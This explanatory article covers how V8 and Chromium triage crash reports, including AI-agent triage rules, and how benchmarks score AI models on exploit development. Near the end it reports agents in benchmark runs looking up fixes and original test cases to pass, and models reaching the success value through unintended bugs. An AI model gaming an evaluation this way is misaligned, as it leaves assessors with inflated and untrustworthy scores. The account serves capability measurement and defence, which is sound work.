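Failed attempts at exploitation are weaker evidence, and their value depends on how long people tried, how well they knew the engine and how many routes they considered. STAR Labs' failed attempts and the source code both support the view that the CHECKs in CVE-2026-0899 work. The attempts are less informative about other code that might use the wrong function number before reaching the checks.

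How simple a bug looks is a poor guide to what a more skilled person could do with it. elttam's *simple bugs with complex exploits* examines a V8 bug whose consequences were more serious than its appearance suggested. The original reporter combined the bug with the compiler's assumptions about types to create an array whose recorded length was much larger than the memory allocated for it. Someone who examined only the first wrong value might have missed this, because the dangerous step happened in another part of the engine.

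If the question remains open, a report can show where the investigation stopped. For the callee bug, it could state that the engine tries to store the global object as a callee, and that the reporter had not checked whether later code treats the object as a function. It could also note that the test case calls `noDFG` and `noFTL`, shell functions that keep a function out of the optimising compilers. Someone else could then try to reproduce the failure without those calls and read the code that uses the callee.

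## How crash reports are sorted and how many prove to be vulnerabilities

A crash report usually gets a label before anyone has found the cause of the crash. For V8, the first label often comes from ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers and sorting the crashes they find. ClusterFuzz files its reports on Chromium's tracker, where engineers confirm or change the label. V8's *Reporting security bugs* directs people who find bugs themselves to the same tracker, because V8 uses Chromium's security process.

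The label affects who can read a report and how quickly developers act on it. Only the security team and the engineers working on the fix can see a bug of medium severity or higher. Chromium normally makes the report public within about 14 weeks of the fix. If a vulnerability gets the wrong label, attackers may be able to read about it before users have the fix. Rating a harmless failure as high severity may interrupt several teams' work unnecessarily.

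Park, Kim and Son (2019) wrote in *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning* that it is difficult to tell whether a crash comes from a security bug, and that unskilled reporters cannot judge how severe their own findings are. ClusterFuzz has to assess severity automatically.

### How ClusterFuzz classifies a crash

When a script crashes the engine, ClusterFuzz works mainly from the type of crash and the stack trace:

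| Decision | Evidence | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a security problem? | The type of crash | A corrupted pointer can look like a null dereference |
| How severe is it? | The type of crash, and whether the process is sandboxed | The type does not show how much a script can control |
| Which team should get it? | The place where the program crashed | The faulty code may have finished running long before |
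| Is it a duplicate? | A signature derived from the stack trace | One bug can crash in several functions |
| Is it fixed? | Whether the test case still crashes | An unrelated change can hide the bug |

According to *Triaging new crashes*, ClusterFuzz can determine from the crash type whether a crash has security implications. By default, it shows crashes that do only to privileged users. It also rates their severity. In *Episode 9*, Taylor (2019) gives the example of a heap use-after-free, which it rates as high severity in most Chrome processes but critical in the main browser process, where no sandbox limits the damage.

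This works fairly well when ASan has identified a memory error. A failed assertion is harder to classify. The three versions of `Values::Get` all produced the same message in a debug build, so any rule that uses only the log must give them the same label and will be wrong about at least one.

According to Chromium's *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes*, ClusterFuzz generally does not report a crash it cannot reproduce reliably unless the crash is frequent. This spares developers many reports they could not act on, but it may also leave a use-after-free unreported if triggering it requires rare timing.

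People can also upload test cases to ClusterFuzz, which then looks for the range of revisions in which the bug first appeared, according to Chromium's *Security Sheriff ClusterFuzz instructions*. The uploader has to choose a suitable job type. If a script fails only a DCHECK and the job uses a release build, ClusterFuzz may find no crash.

Duplicates are a common source of error. On 11 May 2026, ClusterFuzz filed a V8 report from the fuzzer Fuzzilli and assigned it to an engineer. It closed the report later that day, before any developer had responded, because the test case had stopped crashing. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, a comparison of bug-finding tools by Google's Project Zero, Groß (2026) thinks the report was most likely a duplicate of another whose stack trace was slightly different, so ClusterFuzz didn't connect the two. Fixing the bug in the other report would have stopped both test cases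 from crashing.

A system that groups crashes by where they happen could also merge different bugs into one report. For example, several SpiderMonkey bugs triggered the same general assertion about stack frames. If they were merged, a developer who fixed one might not learn about the others until a test case crashed again.

### The engineers who check the labels

Chrome's security engineers take turns as shepherds, who sort incoming security reports. About 75 reports arrive each week on average, according to Chromium's *Security Shepherd*. Two shepherds work each shift. One sorts the new reports, ideally within one business day and at most two, while the other follows up on older reports and answers email.

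The shepherd on duty can close an invalid report, ask for more information or reclassify a vulnerability as an ordinary bug, as happens with most null dereferences. Chromium calls a report theoretical if it describes a plausible fault but contains no evidence that an attacker could reach or exploit it. The shepherd can pass these reports to the developers with a note that the problem is speculative. These reports should not normally get a high priority without new evidence.

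Each root cause should have exactly one report. If several reports describe the same bug, the shepherd merges them into the oldest. If one report combines several bugs, the shepherd opens a new report for each. The number of reports can therefore be higher or lower than the number of bugs.

V8 reports follow a special procedure, in which the shepherd uploads a harmless-looking test case to ClusterFuzz and checks whether it needs special flags or a debug build. If ClusterFuzz cannot reproduce the crash, the shepherd provisionally rates the bug as high severity, assuming that it corrupts memory in the renderer. The shepherd also provisionally lists it as affecting the current Extended Stable release, which Chrome supports for longer than an ordinary release, and hands it to V8's own shepherd.

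A high severity rating on a new V8 report may therefore be only a default. The rating is more informative after a V8 developer has examined the bug and explained why the rating should stay or change.

Chrome's shepherds should also leave failed V8 CHECKs to the V8 team, because these failures "can have security implications". This is consistent with Chrome's general rule that a CHECK failure is a stability problem, since a check can fail after memory has already been damaged. A V8 developer can better judge whether that happened.

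V8 heap sandbox bypasses start at medium severity and get the label `Security_Impact-None`, which Chromium uses for issues that do not affect Chrome's users by default. Chromium notes that the sandbox is still under development. So a report can have the type "Vulnerability" on the tracker even if the bug alone poses no immediate danger to users.

### What Chrome accepts as a vulnerability

Chromium classifies a bug as a security issue if it is known to affect a version and configuration of Chrome that Google ships to the public. If a bug appears only with different compiler settings, Chromium may file it as an ordinary bug or as a vulnerability with no impact on users.

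The test case must also work in `chrome` or `d8`. Memory corruption in a test program such as `unit_tests` does not count, because users never run it and its code doesn't receive the same security scrutiny. Users don't run `d8` either, but it is accepted because it contains the same V8 engine as the browser. A `d8` test case must also work with `--run-as-security-poc`.

Chromium also expects a report to describe the attack steps and the harm to the user. "A page can make the renderer write outside an array by running this script" would meet this requirement, but "This script makes a DCHECK fail" omits the harm.

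V8's developers have a more detailed set of rules for AI agents that classify reports. These are the main outcomes in *V8 POC Classification*:

| Result of the investigation | Classification |
|---|---|
| The bug affects production code that is on by default and survives `--run-as-security-poc` | Vulnerability |
| The crash needs a developer flag or most kinds of experimental flag | Bug |
| The script only makes a DCHECK fail | Bug |
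| A CHECK reliably stops the process | Bug |
| A sandbox check or a check in the hardened C++ library stops the process | Intended behaviour |
| A simulated attacker inside V8's heap sandbox can write outside it | Vulnerability |
| The simulated attacker can only read outside it | Intended behaviour |

Features that `--future` turns on are an exception to the rule about experimental flags, presumably because V8 expects to ship them soon. The rules for aborts are less consistent. One classifies a reliable CHECK as a bug, while another treats safe termination as intended behaviour. Neither is a vulnerability, so the difference mainly affects whether a developer should fix anything.

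### When a failed DCHECK is the only evidence

When a script makes a DCHECK fail in a debug build of `d8` but runs normally in a release build, Chromium's guide for agents and V8's classification rules suggest different conclusions.

Chromium treats a failed DCHECK in V8 as evidence of a possible code-execution bug. Many of these failures are security bugs, so agents should assume that each one is until someone is confident that it is not. Chromium does not count a failed DCHECK outside V8 as a security bug. It does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that an error in a V8 compiler's analysis can remove a safety check from the code it generates.

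*V8 POC Classification* classifies the same report as an ordinary bug. An agent may call something a vulnerability only if the evidence supports it, and a failure that affects only debug builds is not enough.

The two rules can apply at different stages. A new report might start as a presumed vulnerability and become an ordinary bug once a V8 developer or agent finds no effect on release builds. If the investigation is inconclusive, the rules still conflict, because Chromium's presumption would keep the report in the security queue and V8's rules would remove it.

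Chromium's approach is safer for users when a failure is hard to analyse, because a missed vulnerability could harm them far more than an extra investigation would burden V8's developers. But if nearly every failed DCHECK stayed in the queue indefinitely, the label would no longer help developers decide what to fix first.

V8's rules reduce the risk of dismissing a report too early. If a bug leaves a wrong value in the engine, the agent has to investigate whether that value could lead to memory corruption, even if the release build runs without crashing.

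Mozilla has also been cautious at first with some reports. For example, it temporarily restricted access to gkw's October 2025 report. Reporters have to supply a reproducible test case to earn a reward.

In Apple's WebKit, programmers use the macro `ASSERT_WITH_SECURITY_IMPLICATION` to mark assertions whose failure should be reported as a security bug. This gives triagers a better starting point than treating every assertion alike, provided the programmer chose the right macro.

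Google can encounter WebKit bugs through Chrome for iOS. If an outside researcher reports one to Chrome's reward program, the shepherd asks the researcher to report it directly to WebKit. If Google found the bug itself, the shepherd is supposed to file it under the Security product on WebKit's tracker.

### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

Project Zero's comparison shows how much sorting can reduce the number of reports. Groß counted V8 reports from two Google tools, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, between April and September 2026. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, while BigSleep, an AI system, reads new V8 changes once a day and writes test cases for any bugs it finds. Both send their findings through ClusterFuzz.

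| | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports with the type "Vulnerability" | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |
| Vulnerability type, as a share of all reports | 56% | 22% |
| Actionable, as a share of vulnerability reports | 21% | 47% |
| Actionable vulnerabilities, as a share of all reports | 12% | 10% |

Groß calls a report actionable if it is not marked as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one bug-fixing change refers to it. Groß describes the final result as roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep.

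Reports from different tools were filtered out at different stages. BigSleep initially found many problems with V8's configuration and integration, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe flags that did not yet work properly. These problems were real but had little effect on security, and Groß excluded most of them from the count when selecting vulnerabilities.

At the next stage, 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerability reports did not meet the definition of actionable, compared with 50 of BigSleep's 95. Duplicate reports could explain part of the difference, because Fuzzilli runs many scripts at once and several may reach the same new bug before anyone fixes it. The totals do not show how many reports were duplicates.

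Some of the 79% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports that were not actionable may still have described real vulnerabilities. If five scripts trigger the same bug and produce five reports, the developer may mention only one report in the fix, and ClusterFuzz closes the other four when their scripts stop crashing. Only one of the five reports would then count as actionable, even if all five scripts corrupted memory.

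The 141 excluded reports could all have been duplicates of the 37 actionable ones, an average of almost five reports per bug, or they could all have described failures that never endangered users. The counts alone are consistent with both possibilities, but the report that ClusterFuzz opened and closed on 11 May suggests that at least some were hidden duplicates.

In each of the 37 and 45 actionable reports, developers fixed something and the tracker listed it as a vulnerability, but the bugs were not necessarily all exploitable. A V8 report may be listed as a vulnerability because of a failed DCHECK that nobody has shown to be harmless. Developers can fix such a bug without working out whether an attacker could have used it, and fixing it is often easier than investigating.

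The results also depend on accurate labels. Under Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*, shepherds should correct any labelling mistakes, partly because people use the labels for historical queries. The second row of the table excludes reports that a shepherd has changed from a vulnerability to an ordinary bug, but it still includes any that keep a provisional label by mistake.

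Groß also estimated what share of vulnerabilities both tools can find. In the six months of reports, the overlap was about 25%, but matching reports on the tracker tends to underestimate the overlap. Experiments with vulnerabilities reported since 2023 gave roughly 60%. By either estimate, each tool finds many bugs that the other misses. Groß did not compare the cost per bug, because Google had not tuned either system for cost.

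### StateLens

Wong and colleagues report a much higher proportion of security bugs for StateLens, a fuzzer built on Fuzzilli. In three months, it found 68 bugs in six JavaScript engines, 25 of them in V8. At least 35 of the 68 (51%) had confirmed security implications, and some could let an attacker run code.

StateLens uses an AI model to choose which values inside the engine the fuzzer should track. Ordinary fuzzers keep a script if it reaches code that earlier scripts did not. But an unusual combination of values may trigger a bug in code that earlier scripts already reached. StateLens adds code to the engine to record the chosen values, and the fuzzer keeps scripts that produce new combinations.

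The model searches comments, old bug reports and assertions for clues. V8 alone has more than 33,000 debug assertions. One of them concerns CVE-2024-5830, a fixed vulnerability in the code that prepares an object for a new property. V8 first replaces an outdated description of the object's layout, then uses a DCHECK to check that the replacement does not use dictionary mode. An old bug report showed that it sometimes did. The model identified the switch to dictionary mode as worth monitoring, based on the assertion and the report.

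The researchers reran every crashing script on the same version of the engine without their added code, and counted only crashes that happened again. Each of the 68 bugs had its own report and its own fix, so none was counted twice.

The 51% therefore can't be compared directly with the 12% for Fuzzilli in Google's data. Suppose a fuzzer finds ten bugs, five of which are vulnerabilities, and ClusterFuzz files five reports about each bug. If developers link each fix to one report, Groß's method gives five actionable vulnerabilities in 50 reports, or 10%. For the same bugs, Wong and colleagues would count five security bugs out of ten, or 50%.

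The targets also differ. Google's tools test new V8 code for mistakes, while StateLens tested recent versions of six engines and found some bugs that had been there for years. Each engine's developers also decide which bugs have security implications. One bug StateLens found in QuickJS, a small engine often embedded in other programs, is a use-after-free that requires `os.Worker`, which web pages cannot call. The bug could still matter in a product that gives untrusted scripts access to that function.

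In a separate experiment that compared the fuzzers more fairly, Wong and colleagues gave each fuzzer five 72-hour runs per engine, with ten processor cores per run, and removed duplicates by hand. StateLens found 39 bugs, including 14 that no other fuzzer in the test found, and Fuzzilli found 23. This is good evidence that watching internal values helps a fuzzer find bugs, but the experiment did not measure how many failed assertions are exploitable.

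### AI-written reports and AI triage

BigSleep's automatic system started in April 2026 and filed about 17 V8 reports a week over the next six months. Fewer than four a week ended up with the type "Vulnerability", while Chrome's shepherds receive 75 security reports in an average week. The shepherds may have seen more of BigSleep's reports than that final count, since a report's type can change during triage. Google's own system is also just one source of AI-assisted reports, as the influx of bugs in Dawn suggested.

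Unchecked reports can waste a lot of time. Chromium warns that AI tools may invent bugs, report ones that developers have already fixed, or describe a general kind of mistake without finding an example. Their reports can be long, so a security engineer may have to read a lot before finding that there is no bug. Chromium has banned some accounts for submitting multiple low-quality reports of this kind.

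AI can still help find bugs, but Chromium asks people who submit reports to check for themselves that the problem is one Chrome tries to prevent and that an attacker can reach it in Chrome. They could, for instance, build a working test case, generate an ASan trace or debug the crash.

Wong and colleagues encountered this problem on a small scale when they asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search QuickJS for vulnerabilities and write test cases. Codex found one real bug, which StateLens had also found, and several candidates that the researchers ruled out by hand. A single search is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows why someone has to check each result.

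Chromium's guide for AI agents is meant to prevent bad reports. It explains the difference between CHECK and DCHECK, then lists results that are never security bugs, such as CHECK failures, stack overflows and bugs in tests. Without these instructions, an agent could treat every crash as a vulnerability and file many reports that a shepherd would have to close.

The guide also sets rules for the report. A V8 test case should be a single JavaScript file and should not print log messages. A script can print "memory corrupted" whether or not anything has happened to memory, so Chromium ignores such messages and looks for an effect outside the script, such as an ASan error. Agents should leave out CVSS scores, because Chromium has its own method of rating severity.

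V8's developers use AI agents to sort reports as well. *V8 POC Classification* requires an agent to test a reporter's claims before accepting them. If a report describes an arbitrary memory write, the agent uses a debugger to check whether the failing instruction reads or writes. It also checks whether the address or the processor's registers contain values from the script. These checks can expose the common mistake of reporting a harmless bad read as a write that an attacker controls.

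If the agent cannot reproduce the crash locally, V8's *[agents] Mandate local reproduction for vulnerability classification* requires the result "Failed to Reproduce". This is more accurate than calling the bug harmless, because the agent may have missed a crash that happens only occasionally.

V8's *[agents] Add mandatory Audit phase to security triaging skill* later added a step in which a second agent compares the first agent's findings with V8's written triage rules before a person sees them. It also added a list of common classification mistakes. The second agent could notice that the first had called a safe abort a vulnerability. It is less likely to notice a path to memory corruption that the first agent missed, unless it examines the engine's code again.

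## Which crashes count when AI systems are tested on exploit development

An AI model that can turn a bug into an attack is more dangerous than one that can only crash a program, so several groups test models on exploit development, often with JavaScript engines as targets. The scores depend heavily on what each group counts as success.

If a test rewards any crash, a model can score by making a debug-only assertion fail, triggering a deliberate abort or making the engine read through a null pointer. An attacker usually gains nothing from these crashes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that most earlier benchmarks asked for a proof of concept, which shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable but not that an attacker could do harm with it.

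If a test rewards only working exploits, a failure is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the bug may not be exploitable.

### An invented example with 100 crashes

Suppose Model A writes 100 scripts that each crash some build of a JavaScript engine. An assessor sorts them by kind, removes any test-only flags and runs each script on a plain release build and on a release build with ASan:

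| Kind of crash the model reported | Scripts | Crash the plain release build | Corrupt memory in the ASan release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug-only assertion | 46 | 4 | 6 |
| Deliberate abort | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Null dereference | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Stack exhaustion | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Out-of-memory | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Memory corruption | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 13 |

Three of the ten scripts in the memory corruption row work only with a test-only flag. Model B writes just 20 scripts, but all of them corrupt memory in a release build without such flags, and 12 also crash the plain build. The two models then compare as follows:

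| Definition of success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A crash in any build | 100 | 20 |
| A crash in the plain release build | 53 | 12 |
| An ASan report of any kind, with the model's own flags | 38 | 20 |
| Memory corruption in a release build, without test-only flags | 13 | 20 |
| Different bugs behind that corruption | 5 | 8 |
| Bugs that the model turns into code execution | 2 | 4 |

Model A scores five times as high as Model B under the first definition but half as high under the last. The 38 ASan reports include 14 null dereferences and 8 stack overflows, so a rule that accepts any sanitizer report still counts many harmless crashes.

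The stricter scores can also miss something, because a different script might turn one of Model A's other 40 failed assertions into memory corruption.

### Crashes that disappear after a fix

An assessor can exclude many irrelevant crashes by choosing a bug that developers have already fixed and running the model's test case on the versions from before and after the fix. CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, uses this method. According to Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, a test case passes if it causes a sanitizer crash in the old version and none in the patched version.

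Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SEC-bench*, a benchmark of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and applied the before-and-after test to their own reference test cases. A model's test case succeeds only if it makes the sanitizer report the right type of error at the expected place. The best AI agent managed this for 18% of the vulnerabilities.

That score is mainly of historical interest. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Anthropic's Claude models had doubled their success rate on CyberGym in four months by early February 2026.

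Both benchmarks test whether a model can reproduce a particular bug, without requiring it to gain control over memory or execution. If the original bug was a harmless null dereference that ASan reported, a script that reproduced it could pass.

### One set of runs, three scores

SEC-bench Pro extends this kind of test to 103 V8 bugs, 104 SpiderMonkey bugs and 137 Linux kernel bugs. The agent is told which source files to examine, the type of vulnerability and the kind of crash to produce, but does not receive the original test case. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer.

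For the JavaScript engines, the expected crash can be an ASan error, a V8 sandbox violation, a failed DCHECK or another abort. Accepting a failed DCHECK is more reasonable here than in an open-ended search, because developers had already treated the target bugs as serious. The SpiderMonkey bugs were rated sec-high or sec-critical, and 86 of the V8 reports had qualified for bounties. A failed DCHECK can show that the agent has reached one of these bugs, but not that the agent could exploit it.

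Lee and colleagues ran each test case on the vulnerable version, a version with the original fix and a newer version with later fixes too. An AI judge then decided whether the crash matched the target bug, and the researchers checked its decisions by hand. They also calculated what two simpler rules would have given for the same V8 runs:

| Model | Any crash in the vulnerable version | Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | Crash that matches the target bug |
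|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tie under the first rule, Opus 4.6 leads by one bug under the second, and GPT-5.4 leads by a wide margin under the third. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the 103 bugs, so its score partly reflects the time limit.

The first rule accepted unrelated crashes. One V8 task required an ASan error, but GPT-5.5's script instead reached code that was supposed to be unreachable. It ended with exit code 133, the usual result of a breakpoint trap. The version with the original fix stopped the same way. The judge rejected the test case because it produced the wrong kind of crash.

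The second rule rejected 31 of GPT-5.5's 49 valid results. A patched engine may end the script with an ordinary JavaScript exception, which gives a nonzero exit code even though nothing is wrong. The original fix may also have left another way to trigger the crash.

A test can also give the model privileges that an attacker would not have. In an earlier round of the Linux tests, every test case ran with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on bugs that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but 49 of them failed when the researchers reran them without administrator rights. A test-only flag in an engine shell can inflate a score in the same way.

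### Anthropic's severity ladder

An assessor can also grade crashes by how much control they give an attacker. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-tier scale that Anthropic uses for crashes in open-source software. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program executes next.

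Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and recorded the worst crash the model could produce at each entry point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

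If only the lowest two tiers counted, Mythos Preview would score about two to four times as high as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the tier 1 figures already include the tier 2 crashes. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did.

The harm a crash can do also depends on the program. In separate tests, the most critical vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD was a write through a null pointer. A similar bug in a browser would usually crash only one page, but this one would let a remote attacker repeatedly crash a server. An out-of-bounds write is normally more serious, but Carlini and colleagues thought the one Mythos Preview found in the video software FFmpeg would be difficult to exploit.

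They also write that tools like ASan "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and that all 112 Firefox bugs they reported after testing Opus 4.6 were real. An ASan report is good evidence that an invalid memory access occurred, but not that an attacker could use it.

### The Firefox tests

The Firefox bugs came from a project with Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. An early one was a use-after-free in SpiderMonkey, which Anthropic researchers confirmed on the latest Firefox release in a separate virtual machine before reporting it.

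Anthropic then tested whether its models could exploit the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed all of them in Firefox 148. The test program imitated the Firefox process that runs web pages, but without the process sandbox and additional defences.

Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained control of processor registers in 29 more attempts. Counting register control as a success would raise Mythos Preview's score to 210.

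These figures count attempts rather than distinct bugs. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in all of Firefox during the project, so many of the 181 exploits probably used the same ones. A model that reliably exploits one easy bug can score well even if it fails on most of the others. Results for each bug would show how many of them the model can exploit.

The test also omitted the browser sandbox, which an attacker would normally need another bug to escape, so the result is limited as evidence of the risk to Firefox users. In a separate test, Mythos Preview produced a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes.

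### Two tests of V8 exploits

Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 measure exploitation of V8 itself. They differ in what they give the model and in which defences they leave on:

| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| V8 bugs | 185 | 41 |
| What the model receives | A description and a test case that triggers the bug | A description and the fix |
| V8 heap sandbox | Off in the main test | On |
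| Limit for each attempt | Two hours | 300 turns |
| Main measure of success | Code execution through the intended bug | 16 separate capabilities |

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) also include 520 bugs in ordinary programs and 193 in the Linux kernel. They build the ordinary programs without sanitizers, because a sanitizer would stop any exploit at its first memory error. They remove `d8` functions that let scripts read files or run system commands. Otherwise a model could use those functions, instead of an exploit, to obtain the secret value that proves success.

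A model has to retrieve this value by running code it should not be able to run. AI judges then check whether the exploit used the intended bug. Mythos Preview retrieved the value in 226 of the 898 tasks, but only 157 of these successes used the intended bug. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 tasks and used the intended bug in 120 of them. The total number of successes may be more relevant to someone worried about attacks, since an attacker can use any bug that works. The number that used the intended bug is better for judging how dangerous a particular bug is.

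On the V8 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 38 times, GPT-5.5 27 times and GPT-5.4 15 times. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the heap sandbox and address randomisation switched on, 17 of Mythos Preview's successes remained, 3 of GPT-5.5's and none of GPT-5.4's. Address randomisation makes it harder for an attacker to predict where code and data are in memory.

One of GPT-5.4's successes began with a ClusterFuzz report of a five-line script that failed a debug-only assertion in `d8`. In a release build, the script ended with an ordinary TypeError. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause of the failure, wrote a different script that read out of bounds in the release build, and eventually achieved code execution with the defences switched off. It could not do so after the researchers switched them back on.

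An assessor who had discarded this target because the release build didn't crash would have lost a valid test of exploit development. But GPT-5.4 would have passed before doing any of the difficult work if the original crash had counted as success.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, record how far each model gets. Their tiers run in the opposite direction to Anthropic's, with code execution at tier 1. The results below count a bug if the model reached a stage in at least one of three attempts:

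| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the heap sandbox | Got past the heap sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a test counted only triggered bugs, Kimi K2.6 would score fairly close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Kimi K2.6 made no progress beyond that stage. Both models would score zero if only code execution counted.

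ExploitBench's strictest check for a triggered bug requires the vulnerable version to crash with SIGSEGV or SIGBUS, two signals for bad memory accesses, and the patched version to exit normally. This excludes most deliberate aborts in V8, which end with other signals. The check would work less well for SpiderMonkey, whose deliberate aborts usually end with SIGSEGV too.

The scoring can also miss a triggered bug. Lee and Brumley found that JIT compiler bugs rarely crashed.

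Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44% of ExploitBench's bugs with the heap sandbox on, but on only 21% of ExploitGym's V8 bugs with it off. The choice of bugs probably explains part of the difference, because ExploitGym includes crashes from ClusterFuzz, which models exploited less often than bugs reported by people. The two benchmarks also gave models different information and set different limits, so comparing the percentages does not measure the effect of the sandbox.

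### What to record about a target

A score is easier to interpret if the assessor publishes a record of each target. This one is for an invented V8 bug:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Revision | The exact vulnerable revision and the revision that fixed the bug |
| Build settings | The complete `args.gn` file, with DCHECKs off and the heap sandbox on |
| Flags | The original report used `--expose-gc`; a rewritten script works without it |
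| Release result | No crash in 100 runs of the plain build; ASan reports an error in every run |
| Corruption type | An 8-byte write past the end of an array; the script controls the value |
| Containment | The known damage stays inside V8's heap sandbox |
| Exploitability | Unknown |

The release result should include both builds and the number of runs, following the same procedure as for any other crash.

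The corruption type entry should record whether the memory error is a read or a write, and what the script can influence. If an assertion fails only in debug builds and has no known memory error, this entry should be "none found". The containment entry should also list any defences the test removes, such as a browser's process sandbox.

Exploitability needs three possible values. It is "shown" if someone has a working exploit for the build and defences being tested. It is "refuted" if there is an argument that no script can exploit the crash; failed attempts are not enough. Otherwise, it is "unknown".

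Whether a bug is exploitable can depend on the build. GPT-5.4 showed that its V8 bug was exploitable with the defences off. It failed to exploit the bug with them on, but this does not prove that the bug is unexploitable in that build, because another person or model might find a way.

For each bug, ExploitBench keeps debug and release builds of the vulnerable version, with and without ASan, and a build that records which lines of code run. It also pins the versions of the compiler tools and libraries so that others can recreate the builds later.

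### Known and unknown targets

Targets with a known exploit have a clear maximum score, but a model may already have seen the answer. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published explanations when they asked it to exploit old Linux bugs. Models can also look up answers during a test. In earlier SEC-bench Pro runs with internet access, agents opened the fix for one Linux bug and downloaded the original test case for another.

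A model can't have memorised the solution to a bug that nobody knew about. Carlini and colleagues therefore moved towards searching for new vulnerabilities, which also gives developers bugs to fix. Old bugs without published exploits offer weaker protection against memorisation, since the model may have seen the fix or a discussion of the bug.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows the highest possible score. Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 17%. All the models together, including some runs with a six-hour limit, exploited 239. If those results are correct, at least 239 of the 898 targets are exploitable, and Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable targets was between 17% (if all of them are) and 66% (if only those 239 are).

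Expert judgement may not narrow this range much. Lee and Brumley report cases in which Mythos Preview eventually achieved much more with a bug than experienced exploit researchers had expected the bug to allow.

Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, and Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they decided the bug was not exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, but the assessor can't tell without already knowing whether the bug is exploitable.

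A verified success on a crash that may or may not be exploitable is as informative as one on a crash known to be exploitable. A failure is harder to interpret, because the crash may not be exploitable at all. Crashes of unknown exploitability are therefore much more useful for showing that a model can develop exploits than for showing that it can't.

An assessor could avoid some of these problems by asking experts to write exploits for recently fixed bugs and keeping the exploits private until after the test, but this would be expensive. ExploitGym lacks reference exploits for many of its targets because they are difficult to write.

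A test that includes both bugs with known exploits and bugs of unknown exploitability should report the results separately. Suppose a model exploits 24 of 30 bugs with known exploits, 6 of 50 with unknown exploitability, and none of 20 that experts have shown to be harmless. A single score of 30 out of 100 would suggest a weak model. Separate results would show that it exploited 80% of the bugs known to be exploitable, plus six that nobody had known were exploitable. The 20 harmless bugs should not lower its score, but they can reveal whether it claims exploits that do not work.
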